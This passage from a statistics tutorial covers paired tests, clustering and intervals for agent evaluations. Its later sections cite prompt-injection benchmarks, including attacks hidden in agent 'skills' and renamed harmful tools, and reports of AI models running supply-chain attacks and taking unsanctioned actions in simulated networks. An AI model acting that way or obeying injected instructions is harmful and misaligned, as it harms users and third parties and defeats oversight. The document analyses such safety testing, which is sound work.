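Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 × Cov(a, b)

The more the agents agree on which tasks are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller this variance. The other reason is run noise, which is independent for the two agents, so their noise variances add up. If both agents have the same V_task and V_within, and r is the correlation between their true probabilities across tasks, then

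Var(difference) = (2 × (1 − r) × V_task + 2 × V_within/K)/T

The table shows the two parts of the variance, before division by 100, for an example with 100 tasks and V_task and V_within both equal to 0.12. In this example, r is 0.9 if the agents attempt the same tasks and zero if they attempt different ones.

| Design | From task difficulty | From run noise | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
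| Different tasks, one run each | 0.240 | 0.240 | 6.9 points |
| Same tasks, one run each | 0.024 | 0.240 | 5.1 points |
| Different tasks, five runs each | 0.240 | 0.048 | 5.4 points |
| Same tasks, five runs each | 0.024 | 0.048 | 2.7 points |

Pairing removes 90% of the variance from task difficulty but none of the run noise, while repeated runs reduce only the run noise. Either one alone lowers the standard error by about a quarter, and together they lower it by 61%. An evaluator who gives both agents the same tasks but uses the unpaired formula will overestimate the standard error.

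Pairing removes only the task difficulty that the agents share. The 0.024 that remains comes from tasks that suit one agent better than the other. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests eleven coding agents on the same 72 tasks in conversations with simulated users, overlooks this remainder when it states that pairing removes the spread of task difficulty, which is large (a standard deviation of 0.283 between tasks, against 0.073 between agents). The remainder matters for a claim about new tasks, but only run noise matters for a claim about exactly these tasks. In the example, the standard errors for the fixed tasks are 4.9 points with one run and 2.2 with five. The difference between two versions of the small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, with four runs of each of 128 tasks, has a standard error of 1.44 points from run noise alone.

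Readers can do the paired calculation themselves if a report prints the correlation between the two agents' scores, as Miller recommends:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

This is the correlation between the observed scores, which run noise lowers. In the example it is 0.45 with one run per task and 0.75 with five, although the true probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. Miller illustrates the reduction in variance with two models that have no run noise, uniformly distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5. He gives the reduction as one third, but the formula gives one half, from 1/6 to 1/12.

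### From a table of runs to a test

The evaluator averages each agent's runs of each task, subtracts one agent's average from the other's, groups the differences by task family and tests whether their mean is zero. Suppose a new and an old agent each attempt twelve tasks five times, with two tasks from each of six families. The table shows the new agent's success rate minus the old one's.

| Family | First task | Second task | Total |
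|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

The new agent is ahead by 20 points on average. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences is the single-agent formula with differences in place of scores:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

Here n is the number of tasks, d_ic is the difference on task i of family c, and d̄ is the average difference. For each family, the two inner sums equal the square of its total deviation from the average. The average is 0.2, so a family of two tasks would total 0.4 at that average, and the six families deviate from this total by 0.4, 0.2, −0.2, 0, −0.6 and 0.2. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.64, so the standard error is √0.64/12, or 6.7 points. The correction for six clusters raises it to 7.3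 points, whereas clustering by task would have given 5.5. With the t multiplier of 2.57, the 95% interval runs from 1 to 39 points.

A sign-flip permutation test doesn't rely on the t distribution. Like the wild cluster bootstrap, it flips signs, here those of the family totals, because each total would be equally likely to have the opposite sign if the two agents were equally good. The observed totals add up to 2.4, and 6 of the 64 possible sign patterns give a sum at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 9.4%. The t interval just excludes zero, but the permutation test doesn't reject a zero difference at the 5% level. With six families, an evaluator should report both results and treat the improvement as unproven.

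Software may not flip the signs of all the differences in a task family together by default. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) flips the sign of each item's difference separately, so a user with task families should give it one difference per family. It tries every pattern of sign flips for up to twelve items and samples patterns at random for more than twelve.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used the family version on 136 tasks in which agents configure software for deployment. The tasks belong to 14 families, which allow 16,384 sign patterns. Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved 75.0% of the tasks. Its lead over the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a p-value of 0.0015, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 5, which resolved 72.8%, had a p-value of 0.59. Ding and colleagues conclude that the tests support some comparisons but not the full ranking. Each model attempted each task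 once, so they could not estimate how much of the uncertainty came from run noise.

A bootstrap can replace the permutation test if it resamples whole clusters of differences. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares ways of dividing a tax problem between agents. It averages five runs for each of 40 cases and resamples the cases. It calls a configuration materially better only if the interval for the difference in accuracy lies above zero and the average difference is at least 0.2 standard deviations of the case differences. The second condition almost never changes the result, because with 40 cases the interval excludes zero only if the average difference is at least about 0.31 standard deviations.

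### One run per task

If each agent attempts each task once, a task has four possible outcomes: both agents succeed, both fail, only A succeeds, or only B succeeds. McNemar's test uses only the last two groups, the discordant tasks. If the agents are equally good, each discordant task is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose A solves 65 of 100 tasks and B solves 55, with 18 tasks solved only by A and 8 only by B. The exact p-value is twice the chance of 18 or more heads in 26 fair coin tosses, or 7.6%. Comparing 65% with 55% as if the agents had attempted different tasks would give about 15%. A normal approximation divides the 10-task lead by √26, which gives a z-score (the difference in standard errors) of 1.96. That corresponds to a p-value of about 5%, the conventional threshold, which is too low here. evalci uses the exact test when fewer than 25 tasks were solved by only one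 agent, and a corrected approximation above that, which gives 7.8% here.

McNemar's test treats tasks as independent, so it isn't suitable when they come from a few families. It also takes only one pair of results per task, so five runs of each of 100 tasks should not be entered as 500 pairs.

### Matching runs, and sharing environment seeds

Run 1 of agent A and run 1 of agent B usually have nothing in common except their number. Suppose each agent succeeds in three of its five runs of a task. If both succeeded in runs 1 to 3, matching by number gives no discordant pairs. If B succeeded in runs 3 to 5, there are four. Renumbering the runs can therefore change the result of a test on run pairs, although the evidence is the same.

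The matched pairs are not independent either. In the example with 100 tasks and five runs, treating the 500 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 2.7, or 2.7 instead of 4.1 if r is 0.5 rather than 0.9. Averaging over runs first avoids both problems. Wang makes the same point about variance components, which are more accurate when calculated from every combination of A's and B's runs on a task than from only the pairs with the same run number.

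Matching runs by number makes sense if the two runs share an environment seed, so that both agents meet, for example, the same impatient customer. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that using the same n seeds for both alternatives lowers the variance of the difference by 2/n times the covariance between their results on a seed. The paper compares tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds. The correlation between the two policies' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across outcomes and objectives. In one comparison, the paired interval for income per head was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one.

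Language-model agents will gain much less from shared seeds. Sharma's seeds fix all the randomness in the simulation, including how the policies learn. For an agent, seeds fix only "the world side of a run", in the words of *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory. In our example, seeds that affect both agents equally would remove V_env from the run noise. According to the DigiWorld measurements, V_env is between 2% and 40% of the variance of a run, so the standard error with five runs would fall from 2.7 points to between 1.8 and 2.6.

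The gain from giving both agents the same seeds can be far larger if all tasks share a few seeds. Suppose V_env = 0.004, each agent is run with two seeds, and each seed helps or hurts all tasks alike. If the agents use different seeds, the difference between their scores has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, however many tasks there are. Using the same two seeds for both agents removes this minimum to the extent that the seeds affect both agents equally.

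As with seeds shared between tasks, giving two agents the same seed may not give them the same conditions, because many simulators draw all their random numbers from one stream. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the problem in simulated epidemics, where once an intervention changes one event, every later event receives a different number from the one it had in the baseline. The same happens with two agents as soon as one makes an extra tool call. Tying each draw to a named event, such as the first reply of a particular service, fixes this. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies this technique for training agents, includes the caveat that the same draw can still have different consequences after different actions, and gives a counterexample to the claim that shared draws always reduce variance. Sharma likewise notes that a negative correlation makes a paired design worse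 than independent seeds.

Few seeds also limit what a test can find. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a sign-flip test on the difference for each training seed and reports that no improvement was significant with three seeds. Du presents this as a safe default for small gains, but with three seeds the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 25%, so the test would miss an improvement of any size.

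### Wang's measurements of paired noise

Wang measured how large these variances are in practice by comparing all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers. Wang calls run noise *prediction noise*. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions. In a paired comparison, it arises because the true gap between two models varies from question to question.

With one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. This is also the variance of a single model's score, so the difference has about the same standard error as one model's score. The unpaired formula would give a standard error √2 times larger. For two agents near 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points.

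Wang explains the pattern with the beta distribution. Suppose two models of similar accuracy have the same chance of success on every question, and those chances follow a beta distribution with a concentration of one. The intraclass correlation is then 0.5, so half of each model's variance is prediction noise. Pairing removes the variance from shared difficulty and leaves p(1 − p)/2 of noise from each model, for a total of p(1 − p). In our example, the paired variance is 0.264, close to the predicted 0.24.

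The second finding is that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise between models. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half of that from prediction noise. Averaging several answers per question therefore makes a paired test much more sensitive. For the 164-problem coding benchmark HumanEval, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 12 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

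Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model checkpoint, testing both on SWE-bench Verified during training. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. A paired bootstrap with one attempt per task gave a z-score of 1.7 (a p-value of about 9%). Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5 (a p-value of about 0.05%). Data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise in this comparison, so the formula above predicts a z-score of about 3.6. The averaged result compares the runs over a stretch of training, not at any single checkpoint.

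Wang names several exceptions. When models score near chance by guessing on multiple-choice tests, their noise is closer to that of independent answers. At low temperatures, data noise can exceed prediction noise, so averaging helps less. One coding system that chose its answers with a deterministic filter was an outlier on SWE-bench Verified. The data cover only tests scored as right or wrong, and Wang plots only pairs of models with similar accuracy.

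The agent with the higher average is not always the more useful one. Suppose agent A succeeds 10% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%, but if a program can check each attempt, A will eventually solve every task by retrying, while B will still solve only half. With enough runs, even a one-point gap will be statistically significant in a paired test, so the evaluator has to decide separately whether a gap that size matters.

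Wang's most important omission for agents is clustering. The z-score of 3.5 is calculated as if the 500 tasks were independent, although they come from 12 repositories. If one training run improved mainly on Django, the evidence for a general improvement would be weaker than the z-score implies.

### Overlapping intervals and one error bar per agent

A paired test can find differences between two agents that many readers would miss by checking whether the agents' intervals overlap. In the example with five runs per task, each agent's 95% interval is ±7.4 points, so the intervals separate only when the scores differ by almost 15 points. In the paired test, a difference of 5.3 points is enough for significance. Agents that differ by 10 points would have overlapping intervals and a paired z-score of 3.7.

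Another shortcut is to check whether one agent's score lies outside the other's interval. For unpaired results, this threshold is too small by a factor of √2. Wang notes that Meta's Llama 3 report gives intervals of about ±7 points on HumanEval, so by the same method two models would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant. With one run per task and a paired test, the shortcut happens to be about right, because the paired standard error is close to that of a single score.

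Leaderboards commonly print one error bar per agent, but the error of a paired difference depends on which two agents are compared. With five runs of 100 tasks, it is 2.7 points if the agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 and 4.1 points if the correlation is 0.5. Some leaderboards have bootstrapped each model's difference from a fixed reference model. Wang objects that two similar models can both differ greatly from the reference, so both get wide error bars even if the difference between them is measured precisely. Wang still considers a single error bar per model workable for tests with one answer per question, where the total noise was nearly the same for all pairs. A table of paired differences is safer when scores are averaged over multiple runs.

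### Many comparisons

Eleven agents make 55 pairs. If all eleven were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about three false discoveries on average. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Ding and colleagues' p-value of 0.0015 would remain significant after this correction over all 21 pairs of their seven models, since the strictest threshold is 0.0024.

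In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents either a task-specific plan or shuffled words of the same length. The plan raised Qwen Turbo's success rate by 13.3 points (p = 0.017), but correcting for the five models tested raises the p-value to 0.086. The average gain over four models was 7.2 points, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4 computed by resampling whole tasks. A 95% interval computed the same way would reach roughly to zero.

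The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the differences an evaluator reports, which suits a long leaderboard better than a single claim that an agent is safe. The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. With this correction, UserSWE finds significant differences in 17 of its 55 pairs on its own score, LDPR, but in only 5 on whether the agent resolved the task.

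*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 language models by the speed of their code, tests all 78 pairs of models with Holm's correction. It lists every model that no other model significantly beats as a tied leader. This is better than declaring the top scorer the winner, but a tie means only that the test found no significant difference, and with very few problems all 13 models would be tied leaders.

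*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, has a similar weakness. It compares two variants of a model across six pairings of system and benchmark, with one run per task. It finds no significant difference after Holm's correction and concludes that the variants show no directional difference. In our example with 100 tasks and one run each, a paired test would miss a real 10-point difference about half the time. An evaluator needs an equivalence test to claim that two agents are equally good. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) averages three runs per task, bootstraps the paired differences by task, and accepts equivalence only if the whole 95% interval lies within a fixed margin around zero.

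### Missing and failed runs

Runs can crash, time out or never start, and if one agent loses more runs than the other, dropping them can bias the comparison. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues planned 1,440 runs, but 213 are missing. They paired runs by repetition number without establishing that the paired runs shared any random draws. This does little harm to the interval because they resampled whole tasks, but it discards any run whose counterpart is missing. One of the five models had only 27 matched pairs, while the others had 60 to 69.

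Zhang and colleagues had 265 pairs, 25 of which contained a run that ended before the agent received its plan or shuffled text. They kept these 25 because dropping runs according to how they ended can make the two groups differ. Without these pairs, the estimated gain was 7.5 points instead of 7.2.

### A security comparison worked through

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, asked whether an agent's measured security depends on the names of a benchmark's tools. They compared the same agent under different versions of a benchmark, called arms, using 28,904 runs across three benchmarks. The statistics are the same as for comparing two agents.

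In Agent Security Bench, an attacker tries to get the agent to use a harmful tool. Replacing names such as "DNSPoisoning" with neutral ones such as "DNSConfiguration" raised the attack success rate of GPT-5-mini from 36.7% to 48.3%, counting only runs in which the agent never refused. The 95% interval for the increase is 4.4 to 19.1 points. Each arm had 36 tools with 15 runs each, and Karamchandani and colleagues clustered by tool because the renaming applied to each tool as a whole. Treating all the runs as independent would narrow the interval from ±7.3 points to about ±5.9. Pairing doesn't remove the need to cluster here, because the effect of a new name varies from tool to tool.

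The benchmark's files listed runs in order of completion and had no task identifiers, so Karamchandani and colleagues could not pair individual tasks. Instead, they combined the five tasks for each tool and repetition and paired these groups across arms. The repetition numbers are arbitrary, but clustering by tool keeps all of a tool's repetitions together. When they left out each tool in turn, the effect stayed between 9.9 and 13.0 points.

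Among Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, 4.1% failed with the original names and 5.9% with the neutral ones. Attack success was 13.2 points higher with the neutral names when failed runs are excluded, 12.0 points higher when they count as unsuccessful attacks, and 13.9 points higher when they count as successful ones. All three intervals lie above zero. These rules treat failures the same way in both arms, but even if every failure counted as a successful attack under the original names and an unsuccessful one under the neutral names, the increase would still be about 8 points.

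In the second benchmark, MCPTox, two of the nine arms turned out to be identical byte for byte, so any difference between their results was noise. Compared with the original names, one appeared to lower GPT-5-mini's attack success rate by 1.0 point and the other by 3.1. An effect of two or three points in this benchmark could therefore easily be run-to-run noise. Explicitly threatening names lowered the rate by 11.0 points, which is well beyond that range.

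Karamchandani and colleagues ran ten planned tests on MCPTox and applied Holm's correction separately to the five for each model. Only one test remained significant. Another, on Haiku 4.5, had an interval from −7.2 to −0.8 points, but its p-value rose from 0.014 to 0.068 after correction. They did not include the 11-point drop in the corrected tests and label it descriptive. They made no correction for Agent Security Bench, but the interval widths suggest that the main effect on both models would remain significant after correcting for all ten comparisons of arms.

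Results on the third benchmark, AgentDojo, showed a kind of error that neither pairing nor clustering removes. Giving a tool a threatening name lowered success by 5.4 points on ordinary tasks that needed the tool. It also appeared to raise success by 5.2 points (interval 3.5 to 7.0) on tasks that did not need it, although nothing those tasks depended on had changed. Karamchandani and colleagues suspect something like a change in the model provider's service over time, and they treat the 5.4-point drop as only suggestive.

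## How ignoring clustering overstates confidence in reported failure rates

Falsely narrow error bars do the most harm in safety tests, because failures are rare and often come from a few scenarios. A scenario is a task that gives the agent a chance to misbehave, and a failure is a run in which it does.

### Thirty failures in a thousand runs

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent deletes files it has been told to keep. The test has 20 unrelated scenarios with 50 runs each, and the agent fails in 30 of the 1,000 runs (3%). Of these failures, 24 occur in one scenario, 6 in another, and none in the other 18. The developer will release the agent only if the failure rate is below 5%.

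The formula for independent runs gives a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points, and a 95% interval of 1.9% to 4.1%, so the agent passes on this calculation.

If each scenario is a cluster, the data are 20 failure rates: 48%, 12% and eighteen zeros. Their squared distances from their mean of 3% add up to 0.227. Dividing by 19 gives a variance of 0.0119. Dividing that by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, four and a half times the first figure.

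Run noise has a variance of 0.0181, which contributes 0.0181/50 to the variance of the scenario failure rates. Subtracting this leaves a between-scenario variance of 0.0116, so the intraclass correlation is 0.0116/(0.0116 + 0.0181), or 0.39. With 50 runs per scenario, the design effect is about 20, so the 1,000 runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 50 independent runs would.

The 3% failure rate depends mostly on one scenario. Leaving that scenario out lowers the rate to 0.6%, while leaving out any one of the eighteen scenarios with no failures raises it only to 3.2%.

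The plain clustered interval uses a t multiplier of 2.09 and runs from −2.1% to 8.1%. A failure rate cannot be negative, but cutting the interval off at zero does not fix the upper end, which matters for the release decision. The formula assumes that errors of a given size are equally likely in either direction. When failures come from a few bad scenarios, a sample of 20 scenarios will often contain too few of them and only occasionally far too many, so the upper end is too low.

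A better approach keeps the effective sample size but uses a different interval formula. The test gives about as much information as 50 independent runs with 1.5 failures. The Wilson and exact binomial formulas both accept fractional counts, and their intervals never extend below zero.

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All runs independent | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| Clustered by scenario, t with 19 degrees of freedom | −2.1% to 8.1% |
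| Cluster bootstrap, percentile interval | 0% to 8.4% |
| Wilson, 50 effective runs | 0.7% to 12% |
| Exact binomial, 50 effective runs | 0.2% to 12% |

Only the interval that ignores the clustering stays below 5%. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, and the relevant count here is 50, not 1,000.

The last two rows are approximate too, because they treat the intraclass correlation as known, but the estimate of 0.39 depends on two scenarios. If the true value were 0.6, the test would be as informative as about 33 independent runs, and the Wilson interval would be 0.5% to 15%. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about how scenarios differ can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1. Applied to the 20 scenario rates, it gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 30%.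 That limit is valid but nearly useless, so I expect most evaluators to report the Wilson interval together with the 20 scenario counts.

### No failures at all

Now suppose the agent passes all 1,000 runs. The usual upper limit is the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time. If the runs are independent, this is the p for which (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, or 0.3%. (A common shortcut is three divided by the number of runs.)

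But the agent may always fail in some scenarios and never in others. Fifty runs of a scenario then give no more information than one, and the upper limit on p, the share of scenarios in which the agent fails, solves (1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives 13.9%. The test results are compatible with the agent failing in almost one in seven such scenarios.

These two figures are the extremes. If P is the agent's failure probability in a randomly drawn scenario, the chance that all 1,000 runs pass is

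[average of (1 − P)^50]^20

For a given average failure rate, the expression in brackets is smallest when every scenario has the same P and largest when P is always 0 or 1. The true limit therefore lies between 0.3% and 13.9%, whatever the pattern of correlation, as long as the scenarios are independent.

The results cannot narrow this range because they contain no failures, and the intraclass correlation measures whether failures bunch together. If the failure rate is tiny, a test with no failures is nearly certain whether the correlation is 0 or 1. Calculating a limit within the range requires a correlation from another source. The next table assumes that the scenarios' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, as in the beta-binomial model.

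| Assumed intraclass correlation | Upper limit after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.39 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 13.9% |

Knowing the intraclass correlation is not enough to tell how high the failure rate could be. Suppose the agent fails 43% of the time in 13.9% of scenarios and never fails in the rest. The intraclass correlation is again 0.39, but the failure rate is 5.9%, more than twice the 2.5% in the table. Fifty runs of a bad scenario would almost certainly include a failure, so the clean result means only that the test happened to include no bad scenarios.

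An evaluator could use a correlation estimated from other agents, or from an earlier version of the agent that did fail in the same scenarios. This is reasonable if the evaluator discloses it, but the old correlation will be too low if the developer has since trained away the common failures and only a few unusual situations still trigger failures.

Running the same scenarios more times does not help much either. With 5,000 runs of each scenario, the limit would fall to 0.003% if runs were independent, but it would still be 13.9% if each scenario always passed or always failed. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each without a failure gives a limit of 0.3%, with no assumption about repeated runs, and 299 scenarios without a failure are enough for a limit of 1%. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* uses the same arithmetic to find that certifying an error rate below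 10% takes at least about 29 effectively independent results without an error.

A cluster bootstrap gives a zero-width interval when no failures are observed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, met this problem when they checked whether a saved copy of an agent's environment behaves exactly like the original. After they also saved the position of the random number generator, none of 24 restored states diverged. The upper limit of their exact two-sided interval for the divergence rate is 14%. They note that even this limit assumes random sampling, and they chose the 24 states to cover every combination of a few settings.

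### When ignoring clustering makes the interval too wide

The independence formula gives too wide an interval for the fixed-task rate, as it did for the small coding agent. A developer needs this rate when using the 20 scenarios as a fixed regression test to check each new version for known problems. The rate's standard error is 0.43 points, which gives an interval of 2.2% to 3.8%. The formula gives a standard error of 0.54 points, which is about a quarter too high.

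Stratified designs can also make the independence formula too wide, even for claims about new scenarios. In a stratified test, the evaluator divides the population into categories beforehand and fixes how many scenarios come from each. A repeat of the evaluation would have the same mix, so differences between the categories add no error. If category h makes up a share W_h of the population and supplies n_h independent scenarios with variance s_h², then

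Var(average) = Σ_h W_h² × s_h²/n_h

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides data for an example. It tests whether agents follow harmful instructions hidden in "skills", packages of guidance and files that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. The user's request is always harmless. The 155 cases are split into six risk domains of 25 to 27 cases each. Google's Gemini CLI agent with the Gemini 3 Flash model gave in to the attack in 48.4% of cases, but the rate ranged from 15% for runtime and toolchain attacks to 84% for misleading context. The independence formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points, and the stratified formula gives 3.6.

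This is about the largest gain from stratification in that benchmark. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, success rates differ less between domains, so stratification hardly changes the standard error. It would also help little in the test with 30 failures, even if both failing scenarios belonged to a category that supplied 5 of the 20 scenarios. The clustered standard error would fall only from 2.4 points to 2.3, because the scenarios within that category would still differ so much.

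The categories also have to be part of the design, because an evaluator who groups the scenarios after seeing which ones failed can make the variance within groups as small as they like. The gain applies to a population with the same mix of categories. Jin and colleagues gave the six domains roughly equal weight to cover them all, not because attackers use them equally often.

### Scenarios, runs and intervals in published results

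The table lists what recent publications report about four safety tests. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that creates games in which a language model has a chance to show a given behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. The last row covers a test of supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others depend on. AISI ran this test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, and Help Net Security reported the rates in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

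| Result | Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions on the ActBench benchmark | 266 task pairs | 60 (three by each of 20 agents) | Bootstrap over task pairs |
| Attacks through skills, main results | 155 cases from 47 tasks | 1 per agent | None |
| Attacks through skills, repeated runs | 60 cases | 3 | Standard deviation of three totals |
| Elicited behaviour in games | 204 game scenarios | 15 (three by each of five models) | Bootstrap over scenarios |
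| Supply-chain attacks in a simulation | Not given | Not given | None |

ActBench shows that a large number of runs can give false confidence in a result. Its tasks come in pairs, with a harmless version and one that contains an attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed 15,960 runs of the attacked versions to find out whether harmful content is more dangerous when it reaches the agent through an online service's response or through a local file. Of these runs, 9,199 ended in an unsafe action, and service responses accounted for 84.9% of those. Treating the unsafe runs as independent would give an interval of about ±0.7 percentage points, while their bootstrap over task pairs gives 80.1% to 89.4%, more than six times as wide. Every run of a task pair receives the attack by the same route, so the 9,199 runs give only about as much precision as 230 independent ones.

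Even the wider interval does not address the question Pakhomov and Nijkamp began with. Service responses carried the attack in 84.6% of the task pairs, so their 84.9% share of the failures mostly reflects how the designers built the benchmark. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with an interval of 0.63 to 2.02. They conclude that they cannot distinguish between the two explanations with these data. They also note that their bootstrap ignores any dependence between tasks in the same scenario.

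The main results of SkillSafetyBench come from one run per case, without intervals. Codex with GLM-5.1 has the highest attack success rate, 50.3%, just one case ahead of the Kimi agent at 49.7%. Each agent's rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the top agents reliably. The gap between the lowest rate, 15.5% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the next lowest, 33.5%, is large enough to be real. The 155 cases also come from only 47 original tasks. If cases from the same task had a correlation of just 0.2, each standard error would be about 20% larger. Jin and colleagues do not report how similar cases from the same task are.

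To test stability, Jin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 three times on 60 of the cases. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, which they summarise as 43.9% ± 3.8 points and call relatively stable. The 3.8 points is a standard deviation that measures only run noise, and an estimate from three totals could easily be off by a factor of two. For a claim about attacks of this kind in general, the standard error from all three runs is about 5.6 points, even if the 60 cases are independent, so the interval is roughly 33% to 55%. Results varied much more within the corrupted outputs domain, where 2 of 10 attacks succeeded in the first run and 6 of 10 in each of the other two.

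A set of written safety instructions, tested as a defence on the same 60 cases, lowered the number of successful attacks from 25 to 18, a fall of 11.7 percentage points. Two sweeps of an unchanged agent would typically differ by about 5.4 points, so the defence probably works, but one sweep of each version is weak evidence of how well.

Gu and colleagues report that models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of runs, averaged over six behaviours. They computed an interval of 40.5% to 49.7% from 10,000 resamples of whole scenarios, which are the right unit for most purposes. Had they resampled the 2,687 labelled runs individually, the interval would have been about ±1.8 points. The reported interval could still be too narrow. They sorted the 135 games in their catalogue into 103 families, such as several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but resampled scenarios from the same family as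 if they were unrelated. One game can also supply scenarios for more than one behaviour, and the resampling treats the behaviours as separate.

The third problem is missing results. About 12% of the runs had no valid label, and Gu and colleagues state that their intervals are conditional on the labels they observed. For covert coordination, the models attempted the behaviour in 13.3% of labelled runs, but 96 of the 360 runs had no label. The rate would be about 10% if none of those 96 contained an attempt and about 36% if all of them did. The published interval, 5.3% to 22.5%, includes the first figure but not the second.

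AISI's supply-chain test has the most striking rates and, in Help Net Security's account, the fewest details. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The test was a simulation with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off, and the targets were outside the agents' assigned scope. Both percentages fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. That is the smallest equal number of runs that gives both percentages, but a larger test could also give them.

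If each model had 48 independent runs, which is a guess, the Wilson intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. If the 48 runs were instead eight runs of each of six scenarios, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the intervals would widen to 11% to 59% and 1% to 35%. For GPT-5.5, the one-sided upper limit would be 6% with independent runs and 39% if all runs of a scenario had the same outcome. Astra's rate would still probably be higher than Sol's, since both presumably faced the same scenarios, but a reader cannot check this without results for each scenario. The finding that Astra can carry out such attacks and sometimes does so doesn't depend on these intervals.

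### Choosing the denominator

How alarming a result looks also depends on what the evaluator counts. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026), 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the runs. That is 8.2% of runs, with an interval of about 5% to 14% if the runs are independent. But 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for eight or nine of the ten affected runs. If the runs were spread evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about half of its own. The pooled 8.2% is not a good estimate for any of the seven models.

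Other results have very large denominators. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using its own staff's Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73 in 54,218 tasks, which puts Astra's rate at about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks.

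These tasks are clustered by engineer and project, and a project with an awkward deployment script may produce several flags. If the tasks were independent, the difference of 39 flags would have a standard error of about √(34 + 73), or 10.3, so it would be 3.8 standard errors from zero. It would stop being significant at a design effect of about 3.7, which an intraclass correlation of 0.055 would produce if each engineer had supplied 50 tasks. Rare events usually have low correlations, so the difference may well remain significant, but it is less certain than the count of 54,218 tasks suggests.

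### A guarantee that assumed independence

The clearest published case of false confidence comes from *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, which studies certificates that let an automated judge score agent runs and are meant to guarantee that its error rate stays within a budget. All but the smallest of its seven collections of runs are strongly clustered, with intraclass correlations from 0.25 to 0.81. In one collection, 520 terminal sessions on 13 tasks give about as much information as 30 independent sessions.

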